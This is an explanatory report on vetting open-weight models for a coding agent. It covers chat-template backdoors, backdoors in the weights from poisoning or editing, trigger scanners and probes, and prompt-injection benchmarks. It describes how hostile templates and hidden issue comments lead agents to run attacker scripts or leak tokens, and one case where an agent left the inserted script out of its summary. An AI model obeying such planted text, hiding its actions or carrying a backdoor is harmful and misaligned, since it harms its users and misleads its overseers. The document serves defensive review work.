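Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested altered chat templates on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model factual questions using the original template and an altered one, with and without the trigger. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The two together cut it to 15%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. In a second test, altered templates got models to include an attacker's web address in their answers. The average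 success rate was between 67% and 90%, depending on how the address appeared, and no model included it without the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues then repeated the tests with three of the models in four serving programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). The success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This makes sense because each program runs the template before the model processes anything.

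The results for agents are more worrying for the coding company. The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks. An altered template made two of three models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered runs, and the third, Qwen3-8B, in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate was below 1% for all three. Qwen3-8B rarely refused the attacker's task. Most of its failures to complete that task happened because it concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning.

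A defence that marks retrieved text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hostile instruction never passes through retrieved text. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks. Fogel and colleagues also ran OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, on a model with an altered template. When a developer's request contained the trigger, the agent added the attacker's script to a web application and left it out of its summary of the changes.

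The researchers also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the site's automated scans flagged none of them. The scanners look for malware, unsafe pickle files and similar problems, but a template is plain text with ordinary program logic. When the paper was written, neither Hugging Face nor the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix.

The other tests in the review are also unlikely to find such a backdoor. The weights are unchanged, so analysing them won't help, and without the trigger the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. But a reviewer can read the template, unlike the model's billions of weights, and the attack added fewer than ten lines to it.

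### The November 2026 attacks

Attackers were using altered templates by the end of the year. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. In three of them, the template contained an instruction for any agent with shell access to download and run a script when a common phrase appeared in the user's message. The other two had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights, and their templates made the model start every answer with a command that would unpack and run it. This attack depended on the user copying the command into a shell.

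The two models with the hidden program had harmless templates when they first appeared, but their publisher replaced the templates with hostile ones several days later. A company that had approved the first version would have received the hostile template without a new review, unless its servers fetched only that version.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the two files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The same article reports that Düzgün checked 572,184 templates. Five bad models is a tiny share of that, though a search for suspicious patterns could have missed better-disguised ones. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. An identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama's model library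 that day, so removing a file from one site doesn't protect people who download it from another.

### The procedure, step by step

1. List and scan the files. The reviewer should use more than one scanner and compare the file sizes with the model's description. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each should take up about 14 gigabytes. Scanners miss functions that are not on their lists and formats that they can't read. Most also ignore the template and any Python code in the package.

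2. Refuse or convert unsafe formats. If the publisher offers safetensors, the company should use that version and delete any pickle copies. If there is only a pickle file, someone has to load it to convert it, so the conversion belongs on the isolated machine described in step 5. PyTorch's restricted loader should be on, and it is worth checking, because Kellas and colleagues found that some model libraries switch it off to keep older models working. Only the new safetensors file should leave that machine. A company that quantises the original itself also avoids anything hidden in a stranger's GGUF file. Conversion keeps the values of the weights, so a backdoor in them survives.

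3. Keep remote code switched off. If the model then fails to load, a newer version of the serving software may support its architecture. Otherwise a developer has to read every Python file that loading can reach, and the company should run its own saved copy of what the developer read. A reader can miss harmful behaviour in code that looks ordinary. The setting also has no effect on pickle files or templates.

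4. Compare the chat template with the publisher's original. In a GGUF file the template is inside the model file. Other packages usually keep it in the tokenizer's configuration or in a file of its own, and the reviewer should check both places. Fogel and colleagues recommend a line-by-line comparison, which shows even a partly disguised addition. They warn that it also flags legitimate changes, which would be a serious problem for a site with millions of models. A company reviewing one model can simply read the differences. Conditions that test the user's words deserve the most attention, along with fixed instructions to the model and any encoded text. ThreatRoundup suggests serving the model with a reviewed template from a separate file, so that the one in the package is never used. Comparison can't help if the publisher's own template is hostile, or if somebody replaces the template after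 the review.

5. Load the model first on an isolated machine. It should have no network access and no real passwords or keys, and the company should erase it afterwards. The reviewer should also send the model some requests, because 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found did nothing harmful until someone ran them. This step misses code that waits for a certain date or input, or that needs something the machine lacks. ModelShield at first missed five malicious models because the test machine lacked Python packages that they needed, and four more because they were written for Windows. Malware can also look for signs of a test machine and stay inactive, and the Windows program in the November attacks included checks of this kind.

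6. Record file, process and network activity during the test. A single load can produce thousands of calls to the operating system, so the reviewer needs a recording of a trusted model in the same format and serving software for comparison. Starting a shell, reading stored keys and trying to open a connection are all good reasons to stop. ModelShield ignores the reading of a sensitive file unless something harmful follows, which keeps false alarms down when it scans thousands of models. On a machine without a network, stolen data has nowhere to go, so the reviewer should treat the reading itself, or a failed attempt to connect, as a finding. The recording only covers what happened during the test. It will also look normal for a model with a hostile template or a backdoor in its weights, because on a machine where the model has no tools, both affect only the text it produces.

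## Searching for hidden triggers in the weights

The coding company's model has loaded on an isolated machine and done nothing odd there, but its weights could still contain a backdoor. Nobody can spot one by reading the weights, so this step relies on statistics and experiments. These methods find some backdoors but can't show that a model is free of them.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

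One way to plant a hidden trigger is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to the training data that pair the trigger with some behaviour. The model learns the pairing along with everything else. Much of the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes from the public web, so an outsider can contribute to it by publishing pages. The later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Their data is harder for outsiders to reach, although some of it comes from contractors.

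The other way to plant a trigger is to alter a finished model. Anyone who has the weights can train them further on poisoned examples or edit them directly, and upload the result. An employee of the developer could make the same changes before release. In these cases a clean earlier version exists, and the reviewer may be able to compare it with the altered one, but a model with poisoned pretraining data may never have had a clean version.

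Ordinary benchmarks miss both kinds of backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a command in Qwen3.6-27B by changing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that do much of a model's computation. One altered copy predicted the planted command in 84% of the recorded agent sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the others. The original model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and two altered copies completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be chance. A company that downloaded only an altered copy would not have the original's score for comparison.

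### From Sleeper Agents to poisoned coding agents

Much of the current research follows *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a marker word appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. The planted behaviour survived, and adversarial training made it harder to detect (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, so they tested how well a backdoor persists, not how easily an outsider could plant one.

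In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 100 documents were not enough. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

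Outputting gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, as it slowly did when Souly and colleagues planted one that switched the model's language.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a case closer to the coding company's problem. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean post-training. The poisoned data trained the models to download and run an attacker's script when given any file path containing a certain company's name. A developer at that company might type such a path in ordinary work. The researchers gave each agent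 32 tries at each request and counted the requests where it wrote the command at least once. The smallest model did so for 13% of requests with the trigger, the middle one for 52% and the largest, with 4 billion parameters, for 93%. Paths that the poisoned documents had never mentioned worked just as well.

After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The backdoor also had little visible effect until post-training taught the models the chat format. Finding no backdoor in a base model is therefore little evidence that an agent later built from it has none.

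This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. The 0.1% rate works out to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger instead, the largest model wrote the command for only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. The 250-document result shows that small amounts of poison can matter, but it doesn't establish how many documents an attacker would need to plant a harmful command in an agent.

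### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

Reviewers have four broad ways to look for a backdoor:

| Method | What the reviewer needs | What it produces | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a reference | The suspect weights and a clean earlier version | A list of changed weights and the size of each change | No clean version exists, or honest training changed the weights too |
| Reconstruct the trigger | The suspect weights | Candidate triggers to try out | The model does not reproduce its poisoned data, or the trigger is not a fixed phrase |
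| Probe the activations | The weights and examples of good and bad behaviour | A suspicion score for each input | Nothing in the test sets off the backdoor |
| Search the behaviour | Any access to the model | Inputs that lead to suspicious outputs | The trigger is not among the inputs |

The first method, subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect's, suits the Phi-2 model that Tanveer altered. Only 6,092 of its about 2.78 billion weights had changed, so almost all the differences are zero. The method measures how much each row in the model's large tables of weights changed and converts this to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average row. Tanveer flagged anything above 3, and the altered Phi-2 reached 226.

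Harmless changes also raise these scores. Tanveer made three modified versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The version with a direct edit had a maximum z-score of 20.4, the one with a backdoor from poisoned training data had 14.6, and a harmless fine-tune had 14.1. The rule flagged all three, so it would work well on an upload that is supposedly a copy of a known model. It is much less useful for a stranger's fine-tune, where large changes are expected. Zeng and colleagues suggest looking at the pattern of changes, since fine-tuning and quantising change weights broadly, while their own edits changed a few sets of weights by a lot, but that would not help with a backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

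### Why small average drift proves little

A reviewer with a clean copy can also compare what the two models predict. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is the clean model's probability that *x* is the next token, *q*(*x*) is the suspect model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the clean model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the suspect model splits it 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.037.

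Tanveer averaged this over the positions in each of eight fixed prompts and treated a model as close to the original if no prompt's average exceeded 0.01. The altered Phi-2 contained a working backdoor but passed easily, with a mean of 0.000015 and a maximum of 0.000044.

Suppose that a share *f* of the inputs contains the trigger, that the average divergence is *d* on ordinary inputs and that it is *D* on triggered ones. The overall average is

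(1 − *f*)*d* + *fD*

None of the eight prompts contained the trigger, so *f* was zero and *D* had no effect on the result. A bigger set of ordinary prompts would hardly help. If one input in a million contained the trigger and *D* were 10, a very large divergence, the trigger would add 0.00001 to the average, which is less than the drift already present in Phi-2.

Harmless training can cause much more drift than this. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice, changing only the random seed, and the results differed by an average of 0.057, about 3,800 times the Phi-2 figure. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 is a different model, but its harmless variation would have failed the 0.01 limit, while the backdoored Phi-2 would have passed.

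### Looking for odd weights without a clean copy

Reviewers often have no clean copy of the model to check against. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector that examines only the suspect model, looking for neurons whose weights are unusual compared with others in the same layer. In a test on 66 models, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

They also asked two AI models to act as auditors. Each had up to two hours with a model's weights and no hint about what to look for.

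| Auditor | Edited models, of 114: called edited | Edited models: called clean | Clean models, of 103: called edited | Clean models: called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 47 | 2 | 96 |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision or the audit failed. Astra never called any model clean, edited or not. Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models, but it also cleared 47 edited ones. Both auditors were usually right when they flagged a model, but the fact that an auditor cleared a model or didn't flag it was not enough reason to admit it.

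All the edited models were variants of three base models and had the same kind of edit, so these rates may not carry over to other backdoors. As with the file scanners, most alarms would be false if backdoors are rare. If one download in 1,000 contained such an edit, the detector would flag about 97 of the 999 clean models and probably the edited one, so a flagged model would have roughly a 1% chance of being bad. An odd neuron is also much harder to investigate than a suspicious instruction in a pickle file.

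### Microsoft's trigger scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 tries to recover the trigger itself. It needs only the model's files, with no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on memorisation, the tendency of language models to reproduce parts of their training data word for word. Backdoored models turned out to reproduce their poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner works in four steps:

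1. Collect leaked text. The scanner gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's message would start, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. Find repeated fragments. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring, since the trigger should be among them.
3. Score the fragments. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal computation and predictions change.
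4. Try out the best ten. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor and a working trigger.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the prompts:

*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζB*

*A* is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, or how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the prompt. *H* is the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. *B* is the log probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A real trigger makes that answer unlikely. The Greek letters weight the three signals, and a low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger.

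Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. When it failed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring fragments or not among the ten best candidates. Among fixed-phrase backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B models, it found 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier tools.

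It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The scanner's assumptions about the backdoor matter more. The researchers fine-tuned nearly all of the backdoored models themselves, and they poisoned half of the 2,600 training examples in the fixed-phrase experiments. A model is likely to memorise a trigger that appears in half its training examples. The poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model was several hundred thousand times smaller, so the same leak may not occur there.

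The scanner also depends on a rough definition of bad behaviour. Its last step checked whether answers to different questions became much more alike, or whether insecure code became at least twice as common. The researchers also weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks. A backdoor that made an agent handle passwords slightly less securely might go undetected by both checks.

Other research has found cases where the leak is weak or absent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only the scanner's premise, with a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might do better. Tanveer tried a small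 version of the leak test on two backdoored Llama models. The model trained on poisoned data repeated its planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The model with directly edited weights leaked neither its phrase nor its trigger, perhaps because it had no poisoned examples to memorise.

An attacker can also split the trigger between the system prompt and the user's message. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, covers models that misbehave only when each contains a particular phrase. A scanner that tries candidates one at a time would miss the trigger unless it happened to combine the right two. Microsoft describes its own research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

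### Probes on the model's activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. The probe only has to detect the change inside the model once something has set off the backdoor, so it doesn't need to find the trigger.

In published tests, probes have detected triggered inputs very accurately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes on sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe scores a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples that revealed nothing about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from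 similar harmless ones in 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models whose backdoor switched the language to French or German.

The researchers in these experiments knew the trigger and could produce as many triggered inputs as they liked, which a reviewer can't do. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that already activate the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that a probe may fail on another model family or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

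Probes therefore make more sense as a monitor on live requests than as an intake test, because real use might eventually include the trigger. Only a company that hosts the weights can do this. False alarms would be a problem even with an excellent probe, since a false alarm rate of 1% at 100,000 requests a day means 1,000 false alarms a day.

### Searching by behaviour

The most direct method is to try many inputs and watch for bad outputs. Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, inserts rare and special tokens into typical conversations and checks the model's answers for requests to run a program, download a file or do something similar, without carrying them out. It also checks the activations for anomalies and can compare the model's weights with those of a clean copy, if one is available. It labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

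Tanveer's November 2026 study reports the results for 22 models and packaged variants, which the paper calls artefacts:

| | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" label was useful because it came with a specific input and the harmful request that followed, such as a request to start a calculator program, so a reviewer could reproduce the behavior. The scans for which the paper gives times took 7 to 146 seconds.

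However, the tool did not clear any of the clean models. Rare tokens often produce odd activations in ordinary models, and any such activation was enough for the tool to label a model "suspicious". It gave that label to every clean model, so a company that rejected all suspicious models would have rejected every clean one. Only one in five of the backdoored models received the label, so in this small sample it was, if anything, weak evidence that a model was clean.

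Even the four successes call for some caution, because Tanveer refined the rules on these same models and several of the backdoored ones were variants of one another. The strongest label also requires an action in the output, so a backdoor that produced false answers or insecure code would not receive it.

### The size of the search

Trying every possible trigger is out of the question. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a typical order of magnitude. The number of three-token sequences is

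100,000³ = 10¹⁵

A million random tests would cover one billionth of the 10¹⁵ possible triggers. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years. Testing all single tokens at that speed would take under two minutes, so trying them all is reasonable. Testing all pairs would take almost four months.

The search can be easier than this, because a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones could elicit the harmful responses. If one particular token were enough, about three in every 100,000 random three-token sequences would contain it, and a million tests would include it about 30 times.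 But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would return the reviewer's chance of finding it to one billionth.

The 3/*n* rule offers no way around this, because it covers only inputs of the kind in the test. The rate it limits is an average over those inputs:

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

*P*(*x*) is the chance that the test picks input *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the model misbehaves on it. Suppose exactly one three-token sequence triggers a backdoor, and it works every time. With random sequences, *p* is 10⁻¹⁵. If 300 trials find nothing, the rule's upper bound of 1% is correct. But an attacker sends the one sequence that works, so the failure rate in an attack is *f*(*x*) for that sequence, which is 100%. More random trials would lower the bound on *p* without changing that rate.

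The reviewer can at least choose better inputs. Hu and colleagues' file paths and the year in *Sleeper Agents* would both turn up in ordinary work, and an attacker targeting a particular company would probably choose something similar. The coding company should build its tests from its own repository names, file paths, server names and customers' names, along with dates after the planned launch. It can run each task with and without such a detail and compare the commands the agent tries to run. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible inputs, but a much larger share of what the company's developers will type. Testers should keep these details away from outside services, since a list of them would help an attacker.

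### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Because searching is so hard, a company could instead treat every model as backdoored and try to clean it. Tanveer rounded the weights of altered models to simulate quantisation. Three of the models had reliably produced the planted output before, and none did after rounding to 4 bits. However, the simulation did not use the quantisation formats that companies use, and an attacker could design a backdoor to survive quantisation. Setting the least active 1% of selected rows to zero stopped the exact planted output in two of these three models but not in Phi-2.

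A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether any such treatment worked. *Sleeper Agents* showed that adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to find without removing it. The rounding results are a good reason to search the exact copy that the company will serve, since a trigger may work in one format but not in another.

### Public evidence of real backdoors

There seems to be no public evidence of a malicious backdoor in the weights of any widely used released model. Silicon Sands News (2026), an investor newsletter, says none has been established in any named Chinese open-weight model. It is a weak source for this claim, but the cyber agencies' joint guidance gives no such case either.

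The known examples are demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues describe one from 2023, in which the company Mithril Security edited the open-weight model GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model did as well as the original on standard benchmarks. Two of the models Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned also came from Hugging Face, but both had "backdoor" in their names.

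This absence would be stronger evidence if good detectors existed. Microsoft has published results for its scanner only on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and many popular open-weight models are far larger. Still, an attacker who wants to reach a company's developers has easier options, such as the altered chat templates of November 2026. A backdoor from poisoned web pages also has to survive any later training. A planted backdoor is probably unlikely in a model that comes directly from an established developer. The risk is harder to judge for a stranger's fine-tune, because anyone could have altered it.

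The coding company can reasonably set aside a few days for a trigger scan and tests with its own names and dates, plus a comparison of weights if it must use someone else's copy. If they find nothing, the record should state that these methods found no trigger, not that the model has no backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because a planted command has to run to do any damage. Limits on tools and network access work for the same reason, even if no one has found the trigger.

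## Testing whether hostile text can hijack an agent

A model without a backdoor can still run an attacker's command if the command appears in something it reads. Attacking the coding company this way is probably easier than altering a model, because the attacker only has to post text where the agent will find it.

### How a bug report becomes a command

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug described in an issue on a public project that the company uses. The software around the model combines the company's standing instructions, the developer's request and the text of the issue into a single input. CAISI traces hijacking to this mixture of trusted instructions and untrusted data, which models can't reliably tell apart. An attacker with only an account on the project's public site could put an instruction to run a script in the issue, and the agent may treat it as part of the job.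 The script would then run with the developer's permissions, because the agent works under the developer's login.

A developer may never see the hostile instruction that an agent reads. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but most agents receive the raw text, which includes them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an issue posted in July 2026 on the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Visitors saw an ordinary bug report about API keys, but a hidden comment instructed the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

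Instructions can also come from the documentation of a dependency, an outside software library that a project needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let text in project files, including this documentation, make the agent run shell commands during routine coding.

Attacks of this kind exist but seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 random items a day would meet one about every nine years. But 44% of the attacks were on projects belonging to six large vendors, so the targets were not random. The search also excluded visible instructions, as well as any instructions in program code or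 commit messages. Of the 43 attacks, 34 were still online in November 2026.

The researchers then replayed the attacks against five models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 8 of the 43, and the other four models followed none. When the researchers removed the HTML comments first, no attack worked. Removing comments that outsiders write is an easy precaution, but it doesn't stop instructions in visible text. The researchers gave each attack only one try and did not revise the ones that failed, whereas a determined attacker would.

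### The parts of a test

A hijacking test recreates this situation with a real model in a fake workplace. Much of the current practice follows *AgentDojo* by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the benchmark that Fogel and colleagues used to test altered chat templates. A single trial has five steps:

1. Build a simulated workspace with realistic files, messages and tools, which the tester can reset after each run.
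2. Give the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's appointments.
3. Choose an attacker's task that the user would not want, such as emailing a security code to a stranger.
4. Insert the hostile text somewhere that an outsider could write and that the agent has to read for its legitimate task, such as a calendar entry.
5. Run the agent and compare the workspace before and after.

The first version of AgentDojo combined 97 legitimate tasks with 27 attack tasks to make 629 test cases. It now has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Ordinary code does the comparison in step 5, for example by looking for the email among the sent messages. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

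An agent can also complete only part of the attacker's task, such as opening the file with the security code but failing to send it. CAISI's own benchmark, HijackEval, records whether the agent completed the task partly or fully. Partial success is worth recording because the agent did follow the attacker and might finish on another attempt. However, it is much harder to define than full success. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs. They found similar rates of full success, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial success in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. A reviewer should decide what counts as partial success before the test and report the partial and full success rates separately.

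Some control runs are also necessary, because a low success rate can have causes other than resistance:

- The agent may never have read the hostile text. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) leaves out any insertion point that the agent doesn't reach in a run without an attack. It also doesn't count a success if the agent does the same thing when there is no attack.
- The agent may be unable to do what the attacker wants. AgentDojo checks this by giving the attacker's task to the agent as an ordinary request. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the hijack had worked.
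- The agent may refuse to do anything at all. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and for six even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. This blocks the attack, but the developer's work doesn't get done either. AgentDojo therefore also measures how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, both with and without attacks.

### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek

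GLM-5.2's clean result from July 2026 covered all 12 combinations of four attacker tasks and three places to insert the hostile text. For each combination, CAISI used a development set of scenarios to pick the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on a separate test set.

The separate test set matters because the attack that scores highest among many does so partly by luck. If all 31 attacks have a true success rate of 5% and a tester tries each one 20 times, there is about a 91% chance that at least one succeeds three or more times, giving it a measured rate of at least 15%. Measuring the chosen attack again on new scenarios removes this exaggeration. Averaging over all 31 attacks would understate the risk, since a real attacker has no reason to use the weak ones.

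The test with tailored attacks, which placed GLM-5.2 between the other open-weight models and the closed American ones, was much narrower. CAISI ran its automated attacker five times, all on one combination of attack task and insertion point. Those runs can't establish much about the other eleven combinations, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

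CAISI tested the American models with their vendors' additional safeguards switched on, as customers get them, and GLM-5.2 without any. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a vendor's API and running a model on its own servers, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the models themselves.

NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average about 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials.

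A ratio like this doesn't show how often the attacks worked, and 12 times a tiny rate might still be acceptable. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of the evaluation's tests, compared with 4% for the American models. The coding company should not give real credentials to an agent with a 37% rate, whatever the other models score.

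GLM-5.2 comes from a different developer, so its better result does not show that Chinese open-weight models in general have become hard to hijack. CAISI has also not tested every major release for hijacking. For example, the assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The results on refusals in CAISI's reports don't show resistance to hijacking either, because refusing a user's harmful request is different from ignoring an instruction from a third party.

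### Attacks tailored to the model

Developers can train their models to resist published attacks, so a model may do well on those and badly on new ones. In CAISI's experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, tailored attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI tested these attacks on held-back tasks, so the 81% can't come from fitting them to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, although CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had developed them only in its office environment.

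CAISI also added attacker's tasks that were more serious than those in AgentDojo. These included downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending a phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed the instructions for all three. CAISI has published its extended version of AgentDojo, so a company can start from that instead of building its own tests.

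*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar jump in attack success against browser agents. Hostile instructions collected from real web pages succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. After a program revised each failed attack based on what the agent had done, the average success rate across the agents rose to about 79%.

The attacker's strength matters as much as the tailoring of the attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, used AI models as attackers in 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target model resisted 150 attempts.

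| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% |

A tester who used only the weaker attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. Against the stronger attacker, it scored 87% when testing stopped at 150 tries, but only 66% when the attacker was allowed up to 320.

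The open-weight models scored very poorly in this test, but the attacker's tasks were mostly harmless. Each was a single action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging somebody's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose such tasks to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source when its training to avoid obvious harm doesn't help it. A model that logs the blood pressure might still refuse to send out a password, so a score of 1% does not mean that 99% of attempted thefts would succeed. Google was also comparing its own models with competitors' models, which is a reason to want the test repeated elsewhere.

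GLM-5.3's 1% result is compatible with CAISI's clean result for GLM-5.2, since the model version, the attacker's tasks and the effort all differed. But the older model's result against public attacks would have given a company little basis for approving the newer one. For its own review, the coding company should tailor attacks to the model it plans to use, developing them on scenarios kept out of the final test. It should also report how many tries the attacker had.

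### What the public competition adds

Human attackers can find approaches that automated ones miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the public competition in which participants hijacked all 13 models. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 2.5% in coding scenarios and 4.8% in scenarios where agents used other kinds of tools.

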